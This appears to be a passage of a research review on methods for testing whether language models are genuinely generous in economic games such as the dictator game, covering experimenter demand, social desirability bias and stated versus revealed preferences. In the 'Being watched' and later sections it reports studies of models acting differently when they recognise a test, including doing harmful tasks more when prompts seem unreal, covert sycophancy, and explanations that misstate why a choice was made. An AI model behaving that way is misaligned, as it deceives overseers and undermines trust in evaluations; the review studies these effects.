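A selfish player also had good reason to cooperate in that game. With the usual payoffs, two players who cooperate for 50 rounds earn 150 points each, and two who defect throughout earn 50 each. The prompt gave the game's length only as "many rounds", so the models could not plan to defect in the last one. A pair that stopped cooperating when the labels changed earned fewer points as a result, which looks more like a failure to find a good strategy than like underlying selfishness.

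Results from the 48 random games support this objection. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. The test is hard because twelve of the games have an equilibrium only if players randomize their choices, and no model came close to equilibrium in any of those twelve.

An easier game from the same set is more informative. Each player has a choice that earns more points whatever the other does, and if both make it, they get 9 and 6 points, the most each can get. Selfish and generous players should therefore choose the same way. Both Qwen models played this game perfectly. Llama-3-70B was so far from the equilibrium that, if its two copies erred equally often, each must have chosen wrongly about a third of the time.

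Confusion therefore explains Llama-3-70B's behaviour better than Qwen2.5-72B's. Qwen could find the best move in simple games with neutral labels, and as first player it cooperated in at most 1% of rounds in each of the six random dilemmas. It seems to have understood the payoffs and followed the instruction to maximise its own payoff. Its perfect cooperation in the named game therefore looks like a response to the wording, though cooperating could also have been a reasonable way to earn 150 points.

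### A disguise that keeps the stranger

A better experiment would vary the familiarity of the game and the recipient's need separately. Suppose a fisherman has ice worth $100 and is about to leave port for good. In one version, the cooling system on a stranger's boat has failed. The stranger can't pay, and each dollar's worth of ice the fisherman gives away saves a dollar's worth of the stranger's catch. In the other, the ice would go to a large supermarket chain, which would save the same amount but doesn't particularly need the money. Both versions have the same payoffs as a dictator game but don't look like one. The researcher then runs an ordinary dictator game with the same two recipients.

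| Explanation | Dictator game, stranger in need | Dictator game, supermarket | New story, stranger in need | New story, supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for people in need | Gives | Gives little | Gives | Gives little |
| Memorised split, otherwise selfish | $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| Memorised split, otherwise confused | $50 | $50 | Erratic | Equally erratic |

The currency trader experiment in effect compares the first column with the last, which can't separate these explanations. The third column is the most useful because a model that gives to the stranger there is not reciting the dictator game. If it also gives more to the stranger than to the supermarket, it isn't just confused. It could still be guessing which answer the experimenter would approve of, since a stranger in trouble is a strong hint.

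The description of the stranger's need must not mention a promise, a law or a friendship, because each of these gives the model another reason to help. The model should also make the decision itself in every condition, rather than advise a player in some, and any stated goal should be the same throughout.

If the options need labels, they should be neutral, and the researcher should randomise both the labels and their order. The researcher can check in separate conversations whether the model knows which option leaves it with the most money and which leaves the other person with the most. It also helps to add a few games in which the same choice is best for both players, like the one Llama-3-70B got wrong. If a model fails those, its choices in the harder games aren't evidence of how generous it is.

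Finally, each condition needs many stories. Phi-4's estimated offers in the yen story and the two rent stories were 53%, 16% and 6%, a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. If new stories varied as much, the average over *n* stories would have a standard error of about 25/√*n* points, which is 25 points for one story and 5 points for 25 stories. Running the same story a thousand times wouldn't reduce this error, because it would only measure the model's response to that story more precisely.

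## Experiments that reveal or hide the purpose of the test

Neither price tests nor disguised games can rule out experimenter demand, which economists also worry about in human subjects. Economists have changed what subjects seem to be expected to do, let them avoid the question, and told them which result the researchers hope for. In people, such hints have a real but usually modest effect. Models can react far more strongly when a prompt reveals what a study is about, though the clearest evidence comes from conformity and personality tests rather than games about money.

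### Letting the dictator take

In an ordinary dictator game, a player can affect the recipient only by giving, which hints that the experiment is about giving. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested how much this hint matters by letting some dictators take money as well. Students at the University of Maryland received $5 each, and the dictators received another $5. The baseline group could pass on any part of the extra $5. Other groups could also take either $1 or up to $5 from the recipient. In the last group, both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

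| Options | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A preference about the two players' final payoffs can't easily explain this drop. A dictator who gives $1 in the baseline ends with $9 and leaves the recipient with $6. That outcome is still available when taking is allowed, and someone who preferred it to keeping the whole $10 has no obvious reason to switch. List's explanation is that people infer what is expected of them from the options they are given. Giving nothing looks selfish when it is the meanest choice available, but restrained when the dictator could have taken $5. Many subjects still declined to take anything, including the 66% who neither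 gave nor took when the money was earned. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar drop in giving when dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

The game would be easy to adapt for a model. Suppose the model and a stranger have $100 each, and the model gets another $100, which it can share. If it gives $50 in this version but nothing when it can also take $100, it might be reacting to a change in what seems expected, or it might be picking the middle of the range, which has moved from $50 to zero. Letting it take at most $20 would separate these explanations, because the middle then moves only to $40. A model that still gives $50 is not responding to the range of options, although it could be repeating the usual even split of the extra $100.

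### Paying to avoid the question

Some people give only because they have been asked. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don’t know won’t hurt me*, let participants leave a $10 dictator game and take $9 instead. The recipient then got nothing and never learned about the game. About a third of participants were willing to leave.

No ordinary preference over the two payoffs explains leaving. A selfish player should stay and keep $10, and a generous player should stay too, because they could keep $9 and give the recipient $1. Leaving makes sense for someone who would feel obliged to give if they stayed, or who cares about what the recipient expects.

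A model could face the same choice between dividing $100 with the stranger and taking $90 without the stranger hearing about the game. If it gives $40 when it has to play but takes the $90 when it has the option, the $40 was probably a response to being asked. The model may also just dislike the task, so the researcher would need a second version in which the stranger hears about the game even if the model leaves. If the model leaves equally often in both versions, dislike of the task may be the reason. Unlike a human subject, the model loses nothing real by giving up the $10, so a high exit rate would be less surprising than it was in people.

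### Telling people which result is hoped for

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, took the opposite approach and created demand on purpose. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven common tasks, including the dictator game. Some participants read a weak message saying that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give more, or less, than they normally would. Others read a strong one: "You will do us a favor if you give more" (or less) than normal.

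Dictators who read the weak message asking for less gave 17% less than those who read the one asking for more. With the strong messages, the gap was 42%. Across all the tasks, the gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations for the weak messages and 0.6 for the strong ones. In another experiment, people played once without a message and once with a strong one. About 65% changed their choice in the requested direction, 30% didn't change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

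People playing for hypothetical money reacted about as much as people playing for real money. This is mildly reassuring for research on models, which always play for hypothetical money, though the real stakes were small.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even weaker demand effects. They repeated five published political science experiments, including one that tested whether people become more willing to allow a white supremacist rally when a news article stresses free speech. They told some of their more than 12,000 respondents the hypothesis, but this had no detectable effect on the results. Even paying respondents to confirm the hypothesis had an effect only in some cases and none on average.

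One possible reason is that people weren't reading, so they couldn't confirm a hypothesis they hadn't taken in. In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019), Gaurav Sood points out that revealing the hypothesis barely helped respondents identify it. In one of the two subject pools, the share who guessed correctly mostly rose by 10 percentage points or less.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects in people. It may not be enough for models, because human experiments may be protected partly by participants' skimming, and a model processes the whole prompt. In the 2019 study's sample of the US public, about 65% failed an attention check, and those who passed reacted more to the messages.

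### From messages to bounds

The purpose of the messages is to find a range that contains the "natural" choice, the one people would make if they had no wish to please the experimenter. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose people in a $100 dictator game would naturally give $25, which the researcher can't observe. Let *b* stand for what they believe the experimenter wants, from −1 (certainly small gifts) to +1 (certainly large gifts), and suppose that

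gift = 25 + 10 × *b*

The ordinary instructions already hint at generosity with a strength of 0.3, so people give $28. The researcher then adds a message with a strength of 0.5, counted as negative if it asks for smaller gifts. In the model that de Quidt and colleagues use, people combine the hint and the message like this:

*b* = (hint + message) / (1 + hint × message)

| Message | Belief (*b*) | Average gift |
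|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | $28.00 |
| Asks for less | −0.24 | $22.65 |
| Asks for more | 0.70 | $31.96 |

The researcher correctly concludes that the natural gift, which is $25, is between $22.65 and $31.96. The range includes $25 because the message is stronger than the hint. If the message's strength were only 0.2, the two gifts would be $26.06 and $29.72, and the range would miss $25. A very strong message avoids that mistake but can make the range too wide to be useful.

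The same method can put bounds on the difference between two games. Suppose that in a second game, where each dollar given brings the stranger $3, people give $35 after the message asking for less and $43 after the one asking for more. The effect of cheaper giving is then at least $35 − $31.96, or about $3, and at most $43 − $22.65, or about $20. People would therefore give more when giving was cheaper even if demand pushed gifts up in the first game and down in the second.

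### When a hope is an instruction

Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, so a model may treat "you will do us a favor if you give less" as an order. It might give nothing after that message and $100 after its opposite. The natural gift would then lie between $0 and $100, which was already known. These results also wouldn't show that the ordinary prompt creates any demand, because obeying a stated request is different from guessing at an unstated one.

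The bounds can also be wrong. They rest on the assumption that a message changes only what people believe about the experimenter, and de Quidt and colleagues note that the range may miss the natural choice if the message changes that choice itself. The risk is greater with models because every line of a prompt helps define the task. A sentence about what the researchers expect may set a goal, as "The object is to earn money for yourself" did in Phelps and Russell's dictator game.

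The strong messages borrow their phrasing from a 1985 bargaining experiment in which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton told subjects they would be doing the researchers a favour by maximising their own winnings. Critics objected that the researchers were telling subjects how to play. The same objection applies to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who prompted models to maximise their own payoff.

Another problem is defiance, where a participant does the opposite of what the researcher wants. The method can tolerate a few defiant people because everyone else outweighs them. But a thousand answers from one model are closer to a thousand answers from one person. If that model responds to "we expect you to give less" by giving more, there may be no compliant majority to correct the average. The researcher would at least notice, because the message asking for less would produce the larger gift.

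A neutral choice would show how much of the reaction is plain obedience. The researcher could tell the model that participants are expected to pick a blue ticket rather than a green one, when the colour has no consequences. Suppose this raises the share of blue tickets from 50% to 95%, but the same wording lowers the model's gift in the dictator game only from $40 to $35. Something other than obedience would then be keeping the gift high. It could be a preference for sharing or a trained reluctance to act selfishly.

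### Naming the experiment

Bose tested more directly whether knowing the purpose of a study changes what a model does. PsyAgentBench includes a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people say which of several lines matches another after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. In the model version, five scripted players wrote the wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model replied. The prompt described the task as either a replication of the Asch experiment or a routine group task.

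gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the study, and in none of 120 trials when the study was unnamed. In the trials where it conformed, it gave the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. With strings of symbols instead of lines, naming the study raised its conformity from zero to 39.2%. Two Llama models conformed less than 1% of the time in every version.

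One of the Llama models, Llama 3.3 70B, did react to the name when it also had a persona that valued group harmony. It conformed in 46.2% of the named trials with lines but only 3.8% of those with symbols, which suggests that it was recalling the famous task rather than deferring to groups in general. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of the trials with lines and 85.8% of those with symbols.

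Naming a study in the prompt did not always produce its textbook result. It did for the framing effect, in which people prefer a safe option when a problem is described as gains and a gamble when it is described as losses. The gap between the two descriptions was 2 percentage points when the study was unnamed and 62 when it was named. But gpt-oss-120B showed essentially no sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whether or not the prompt named it. If the model simply acted out any experiment named in the prompt, it should have shown that effect too. Researchers therefore can't assume that results from the Asch task would carry over to a dictator game.

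None of these tasks measured generosity, and the 83.3% comes from a single model. The name "conformity experiment" may also have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose proposes a control that mislabels the task, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), but has not run it. If the model still conformed, being told that it was in a psychology study would be enough to cause the effect, whereas if it stopped, it must have been following the particular label.

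In a dictator game, the researcher could describe the same choice as a study of altruism, of self-interest or of mental arithmetic, or give no description. The arithmetic label is useful because it states a purpose without hinting at whether to share the money. A model that gives $50 in the altruism study and $10 in the self-interest study is responding to the label. A model that gives $40 every time may be unaffected by the stated purpose, or it may have recognised the game as a test of generosity despite the label. The experiment should therefore also include a disguised game, whose purpose is less obvious.

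### Answers chosen to look good

Mummolo and Peterson use the term "demand effect" only for attempts to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Social desirability bias is a pull towards answers that most people admire, whatever the researcher expects. The two usually favour the same choice in a dictator game, but they conflict when the prompt says "you are selfish", because the experimenter then seems to want selfish play while ordinary norms still favour sharing. Social desirability could explain a $40 gift under that prompt without assuming that the model sees the instruction as a temptation to resist.

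Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found social desirability bias in GPT-4 and other models that are now old. The models took a 100-item personality test, with 1 to 20 items per conversation. GPT-4 rated itself 3.64 out of 5 for agreeableness when given one item at a time and 4.41 when given twenty. Scores on all five traits moved in the direction people admire, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

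GPT-4's answers shifted about as much when it saw one item and was told it was taking a personality test as when it saw five items at once. The shift therefore can't come entirely from longer lists making answers more consistent with each other, though they might also do that. The prompt didn't say which answers the researchers wanted, so the idea of a good answer must have come from the model. Phrasing every item in the negative roughly halved the shift.

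Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much models change their answers to make a good impression. Nine models played 50 invented characters and took a personality test twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, the second set of instructions consistently shifted their answers a long way towards admired traits. The researchers then paired statements that sounded almost equally admirable and asked which fitted the character better. This made the shift much smaller, and the answers still largely matched the characters' intended personalities.

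The large shift shows that these models can identify which answers look good, and that their "honest" answers were not already as flattering as possible. It doesn't show how much they skew their answers to look good without being asked. A dictator-game version would compare the model's usual gift with the one it makes when told to make the best impression. If the usual gift is $20 and the impressive one is $50, the model evidently isn't just choosing the answer that looks best, but if both are $50, it could be. Pairing equally admirable options would be much harder in this game, because a larger gift nearly always looks better.

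Another way to avoid flattering answers is to hide the question among other details. In a factorial survey, people rate short descriptions that vary in many respects, so it is hard to tell which detail interests the researcher. For example, they might judge whether a worker's pay is fair from a description that includes the worker's age, job, experience, nationality and gender. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four such surveys to people and to eleven open models.

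The disguise did not work on the models as it does on people. Models trained to follow instructions tended to judge members of marginalised groups more favourably than human respondents did. In a survey about social distance, human respondents rated people from predominantly Muslim countries as less close to them, while some models rated Syrians as closer than Poles or Ukrainians. Negative biases remained in tasks that raised the subject less explicitly, which suggests that the favourable ratings did not reflect a stable pattern of choice. Weeber and colleagues suspect that mentioning a group is enough to trigger an answer learned in training.

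A model may still recognize a dictator game hidden inside a long story. A human reader might miss the significance of one sentence about a stranger among a dozen details about travel and exchange rates, but that sentence could be enough to prompt the approved answer from a model.

### Being watched

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It can change behaviour in either direction. Bose cites recent work on reasoning models, including a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and colleagues, in which models refused more when a prompt looked like an audit and complied more when it looked hypothetical. The models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. A dictator game with imaginary money looks like a test and is plainly unreal, so it is hard to predict whether a model that recognises this would give more or less.

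Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 argued about whether AI is conscious, and varied what the prompt said about observation. It said that university researchers, unnamed observers or an automated auditor was evaluating the session, that researchers were watching but not evaluating it, or that nobody was watching. The main measure was the change in vocabulary variety between the first and last rounds.

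Variety rose by 24.9% when university researchers were supposedly evaluating the debate, by 22.2% with the automated auditor and by 17.7% with the passive audience. The overall difference between conditions was modest for a study of this size (p = .031). Message length differed much more clearly, and the longest messages were written for the audience.

These are changes in style, and a model could change its style for an audience without changing how much it gives a stranger. The prompts also differed in more than whether someone was watching. Those that announced an evaluation said it covered the model's ethics and how it represented its own nature. That is close to the debate topic and may have suggested what to say.

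The simplest version for a dictator game would tell the model either that researchers will evaluate its choice or that nobody will see it. But an unprompted assurance of privacy is unusual, and a model might reasonably take it as a sign of a test. Researchers could arouse less suspicion by not mentioning observation and instead varying how realistic the situation looks. For instance, the model could be handling a small shop's payments and find that a customer who can't be contacted has overpaid. Returning the money is partly a matter of honesty, so the researchers would still need a case in which the model could help someone it owes nothing.

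Another approach is to compare gifts made with and without signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning. This can identify some cases, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the group without visible suspicion may include such cases. A remark about being tested may also have no effect on the gift. Bose makes a similar point about the conformity task, where the model's stated reason for following the group is also generated text and doesn't directly show what caused its answer.

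Researchers can ask the model in a separate conversation what it thinks the prompt is testing, so they don't have to rely on what it happens to write while playing. This measures what the model can recognise, though, not what it did recognise during the game. Recognising a test also needn't change the model's answers much. In Salecha and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 3 could both identify the personality test from five items more than 90% of the time. When the number of items rose from one to ten, GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations, but Claude 3 Opus's shifted by only 0.62.

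## What models say compared with what they choose

Asking a model whether it cares about strangers is much easier than testing it with prices or disguised games, but it is enough only if the model's words are a good guide to its choices. Researchers who have compared the two since 2025 have mostly found that they match loosely. How closely they match depends heavily on how the researchers ask, and some researchers compare answers that needn't match.

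### Four measurements

| Measurement | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | "Is it important to share with strangers?" | Nothing |
| Prediction | "How much would you give if you had $100 to divide?" | The researcher can check it against a choice |
| Described choice | "Divide $100 between yourself and another player" | Usually nothing |
| Choice with a consequence | "Pick one of these two tasks, then do it" | The model has to do the task |

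General statements and predictions are both stated preferences. Economists infer revealed preferences from choices that have consequences for the person choosing, such as what to buy.

Most results from economic games played by language models are described choices. One typical prompt, printed in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asks the model to divide $100 and adds that "the other player simply receives your choice", but neither the other player nor the $100 exists. The answer is a stated preference, like a person's account of what they would do with an imaginary $100, although researchers often call it a revealed preference. A described choice is still more informative than a general statement, because the model has to name an amount and the researcher can change the price of giving to see whether that amount changes.

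### General principles and particular cases

An early measure of the gap comes from Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 general yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models concrete choices that tested the same principle. The gap is

D = | share of concrete choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it |

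A model that endorses a principle in nine answers out of ten and follows it in six choices out of ten has a gap of 0.3. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.20 on fairness and 0.62 on reciprocity (returning favours and slights), while Gemini averaged 0.25 and 0.29. GPT-4.1's general answers about fairness predicted its choices better than those about reciprocity, though each average covers only four or five general questions.

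In some pairs, the general and concrete questions test different things. In one pair, the general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, and the concrete version has the model choose a partner as "Peter". A model can answer that most people prefer looks and, without contradicting itself, have Peter choose the richer woman.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) focuses on altruism. Twenty-four models rated themselves on 15 statements, then chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios. In one scenario, a friend has $100 and can either keep or donate all of it. The self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, but the models chose the altruistic option only 65.6% of the time. Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism.

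The gap between the two percentages doesn't establish that the models are overconfident about their altruism, because the percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an agreement rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model that gives this rating has not predicted that it will choose altruistically 77.5% of the time. Harsher scenarios would widen the gap without any change in the model. One scenario already asks whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting isn't obviously selfish. To test for overconfidence, a researcher must ask the model to predict its own choices, as Andric recommends for future tests. The models were also advising a friend, and Cook and colleagues found that the amounts models recommend can differ greatly from the amounts they give as players.

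The correlation across models between self-ratings and altruistic choices doesn't require the two measures to share a scale. It was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so self-ratings might predict which models choose altruistically quite well or hardly at all.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link between answers to a standard values questionnaire and choices in 3,000 dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They measured ten broad values, including benevolence and power. The correlation was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for people, but the difference means little because each figure is based on only ten values.

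The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Their choices also had a 0.99 correlation with the average choices of 47 people, although individual people differed widely. Shared training could explain why the models agree. Some of the agreement could also come from the options, which two language models wrote. If the option meant to express power was usually bad advice, models would avoid it whatever they "valued".

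### Letting the model say "it depends"

All these comparisons force the model to take a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters. They first had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. They then derived a second ranking of the values from the models' choices between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

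The researchers then changed only the answers on offer, by letting models reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

| Neutral answers allowed in | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Neither part | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Statements only | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Statements and choices | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore look inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on which answers it is offered. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. For the statements, this removed comparisons on which a model had no clear view, and the stronger priorities that remained predicted its choices better. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, too little was left to rank, and some Mistral models gave a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma.

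Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, and linking all sixteen values in a single ranking takes at least 15. A correlation near zero in the last row is therefore poor evidence that models act against their stated values.

Forced-choice questions can create an apparent gap between what a model says and what it chooses. Suppose a model gives equal weight to generosity and thrift. Asked which matters more, it picks thrift because thrift is listed first. Asked whether to give or keep $50, it gives. The researcher records a contradiction, even though the model never ranked thrift above generosity. Forced choice can also hide a gap, because a model that would have answered "it depends" both times may instead pick the kinder-sounding answer both times, making its words and choices appear to match.

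In Andric's pilot, every model chose the balanced option whenever the scenarios included one. The 65.6% figure therefore describes what models choose when their preferred option is unavailable. An ordinary dictator game lets the model choose a balanced split by giving $50, so results from keep-all-or-give-all questions may not carry over to it.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt and ran the dilemmas again. The match between the ranking and the model's choices rarely improved and often got worse, consistently so for Claude models. Sixteen ranked values are a lot to apply at once. But if models can't reliably follow a written list of their own priorities, their failure to follow the priorities in a persona prompt is weak evidence that they are resisting the persona.

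### Condemning a person and sharing with them

Few experiments measure both how a model judges someone morally and how much money it gives them. Vitali and Banaji (2026) measured both in a pilot study for *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" had said either that the man was more likely to be a doctor or that the two were equally likely to be. The models rated X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, then divided 30 cents between themselves and X. Each model completed the task 210 times for each version of X's statement. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji.

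| | Rating if X said "man more likely" | Rating if X said "equally likely" | Gift if "man more likely" | Gift if "equally likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.49 | 6.34 | 3.92 cents | 9.84 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 | 7.00 | 0 cents | 15 cents |
| GPT-4o | 2.76 | 5.99 | 13.98 cents | 14.86 cents |

Claude's gifts matched its ratings. It gave nothing in all 210 trials with the X it condemned and half in all 210 trials with the X it approved of. GPT-4o condemned X about as harshly as people did but nearly always gave half.

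Nobody had told Claude to be selfish, yet it was evidently able to keep everything, so its even split was neither a script it applied to every recipient nor the result of a general aversion to keeping the money. It may have followed a slightly longer rule, such as "share equally with people who deserve it". The order of the questions may also have contributed to the result, because the gift came after the ratings and a model's earlier answers can pull its later ones into line. Gu and colleagues started a new conversation for every prompt for this reason.

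GPT-4o's mismatch may not be an inconsistency, since someone can dislike a remark and still think the speaker should get half. The result would look the same if GPT-4o were just reciting an even split. The people in the original experiment shared real money, but the models were only told they had some, so both models only described giving it.

The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to another part of the work, in which both models used the sex ratio among pilots to estimate who was likely to be a pilot, then condemned X for reasoning in a similar way about doctors. The charge is weaker than it looks, because when Vitali and Banaji asked the models what share of nurses perform surgery, they answered 0% in at least 99% of trials. If no nurse operates, a man and a woman who have both operated are both certainly doctors, and X is wrong by the models' own figures. That makes a low score for accuracy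 consistent, but it doesn't justify the lowest possible score for fairness.

### Making models do what they choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what economists mean by revealed preference. Twenty models from ten providers chose between two tasks, such as sorting 160 words, and then had to carry out the one they picked. Wang and colleagues criticise Gu and colleagues for describing models' choices in concrete scenarios as revealed preferences, since a model that reads about a runaway trolley has no reason to think it is controlling one.

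In the first experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This held at equal output lengths, so a general preference for short answers can't explain it. The difference was larger in more capable models.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered models pairs of questions in the style of the website Quora. Nearly every model's favourites were "leisure" questions, designed to produce the sort of essay models write when they can write anything. The third experiment used work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and models tended to prefer technical work to real estate. To save money, the researchers cut this work off after 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), but the models didn't know this when they chose.

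Wang and colleagues report how a question's features affect whether a model chooses it, using the Elo scale from chess, which converts to probabilities. All else being equal, a model would choose a question with a lot of scope for a helpful answer over one with little about 76% of the time. It would choose a question only about 14% of the time if the asker wouldn't welcome the honest answer. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy. It could also be tact, but a model that cared mainly about the benefit to the asker should have been more willing to give bad news.

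The models preferred leisure questions, which had them write abstract reflections, to real people's questions. This could be evidence against generosity, but the leisure questions were also phrased as questions from someone, so the models may have thought they were helping a person either way.

The same design could test generosity if the work benefited somebody. A model might choose between sorting 20 words and sorting 40, and then do the sorting. In one version, the extra 20 words achieve nothing. In another, the researchers pay a stranger $1 if the model sorts them, and in a third, the dollar goes back into the research budget. Suppose the model chooses the longer list 10% of the time when the extra work achieves nothing, 15% when the dollar goes to the research budget and 60% when it goes to the stranger. That would suggest that the stranger's gain affects the choice, beyond any effect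 of mentioning payment. Raising the number of extra words per dollar would then test how much work the model will do for the stranger, instead of how much imaginary money it will give up.

The work may or may not be a burden to the model. The tedium result shows that models avoid such work, which is enough for a preference in the behavioural sense, but they may be imitating people who find sorting dull. The promise to pay a stranger also makes the admirable choice obvious. This was less of a problem for Wang and colleagues, because a choice between converting 20 numbers to Roman numerals and converting 40 has no obvious "right" answer.

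Researchers can make the admirable choice less obvious by measuring a model's effort instead of asking it to choose. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. To test generosity, researchers could compare a model's effort on a transfer to a stranger in need with its effort on an equally difficult transfer to someone who doesn't need the money.

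### What an explanation is worth

Models often explain a choice as they make it. A model that writes "I'll give $40 because fairness matters" makes one claim about the amount, which is easy to check, and another about its reason, which is much harder to check.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) compared models' stated plans with their bids in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, so every bid has a measurable error. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a short plan before each bid. Where a plan named an amount, the bid matched it almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

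The researchers then changed the prompts to see whether the reasoning in the plans and the quality of the bids would change together.

| Added to the prompt | Change in the plans | Average bidding error |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the worst case for each bid | Worst-case language rose from 2% to 43% of plans | $3.24 to $3.07 |
| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | None of the 600 plans repeated the point | $3.20 to $1.95 |
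| The possible outcomes, set out one by one | Plans stating the payment rule stayed at 33% | $3.20 to $1.29 |

The first prompt changed what the models wrote but barely changed their bids on average, although two models improved and two got worse. The other two prompts improved the bids but left the measured language almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted set phrases in plans of about 70 words, so they may have missed some relevant reasoning. Still, a researcher who read only the plans would have misjudged which prompts improved the bids.

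A model's explanation of its gift in a dictator game may be just as weakly related to the amount it gives. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, Mistral Small 3.1 gave a new reason for nearly the same offer when it played an accountant. An explanation that mentions fairness is therefore weak evidence that the model gave the $40 because of fairness.

Longer reasoning can also mislead. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause or a bad one, depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. In a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 54 million and moves to 48 million, which it calls "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It then drops to 41 million and ends at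 36 million. One Qwen model wrote more openly that it should aim for a number on the good side of its threshold.

This is better evidence of a prosocial tendency than most dictator games provide, because the good cause affected an answer that was supposed to be accurate. It doesn't rule out experimenter demand. The Qwen model also reasoned that the user wanted the good donation, so it may have been trying to please the user. In its reasoning, Claude dismissed the bet as an attempt to manipulate it. If that reasoning is a poor guide to why its estimate fell, it is also a poor guide to whether Claude was trying to please anyone.

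### When words and choices agree

Suppose a model predicts in one conversation that it would give $40, and gives $40 in another. The match makes it unlikely that the gift was a random slip, and it means researchers can use the model's predictions to forecast its choices. But it provides little evidence about why the model gave. Training that rewards kind answers could produce both the prediction and the gift. So could memorisation, since a model that has read that players in dictator games often give half can predict half and then give half.

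The researcher could also ask the model for a more specific prediction, the price at which it would stop giving, and then run the price test. If the model answers that it would stop once each dollar it gives up brings the stranger less than 50 cents, and it does stop there, a general habit of sounding generous is a poor explanation. The researcher should also have a second model predict the first one's stopping point. If the second model does equally well, the first model's answer may reflect common knowledge about how models or people behave rather than special access to its own tendencies.

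The auction experiment suggests a more direct way to test the "trained style" explanation, by changing how the model talks and checking whether its gift changes too. Researchers could prompt the model for blunt, unsentimental language in one condition and warm language in another, without mentioning money or selfishness in either. If the explanations turn cold and the model still gives $40, its kind language doesn't produce the gift. If the gift falls to $10, the kind words and the kind choice probably share a source, so it would be a mistake to count them as two pieces of evidence for a prosocial preference.

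## Comparing training stages and altering internal activations

If training is that shared source, a base model should not be generous, because it has learned only to predict text. Developers of open models often release the base version alongside the trained ones, so researchers can compare them. Researchers can also change a model's internal activations as it runs and see whether its choices change. Comparisons between versions suggest that safety training isn't the only source of cooperative answers, but neither method has yet isolated a prosocial preference.

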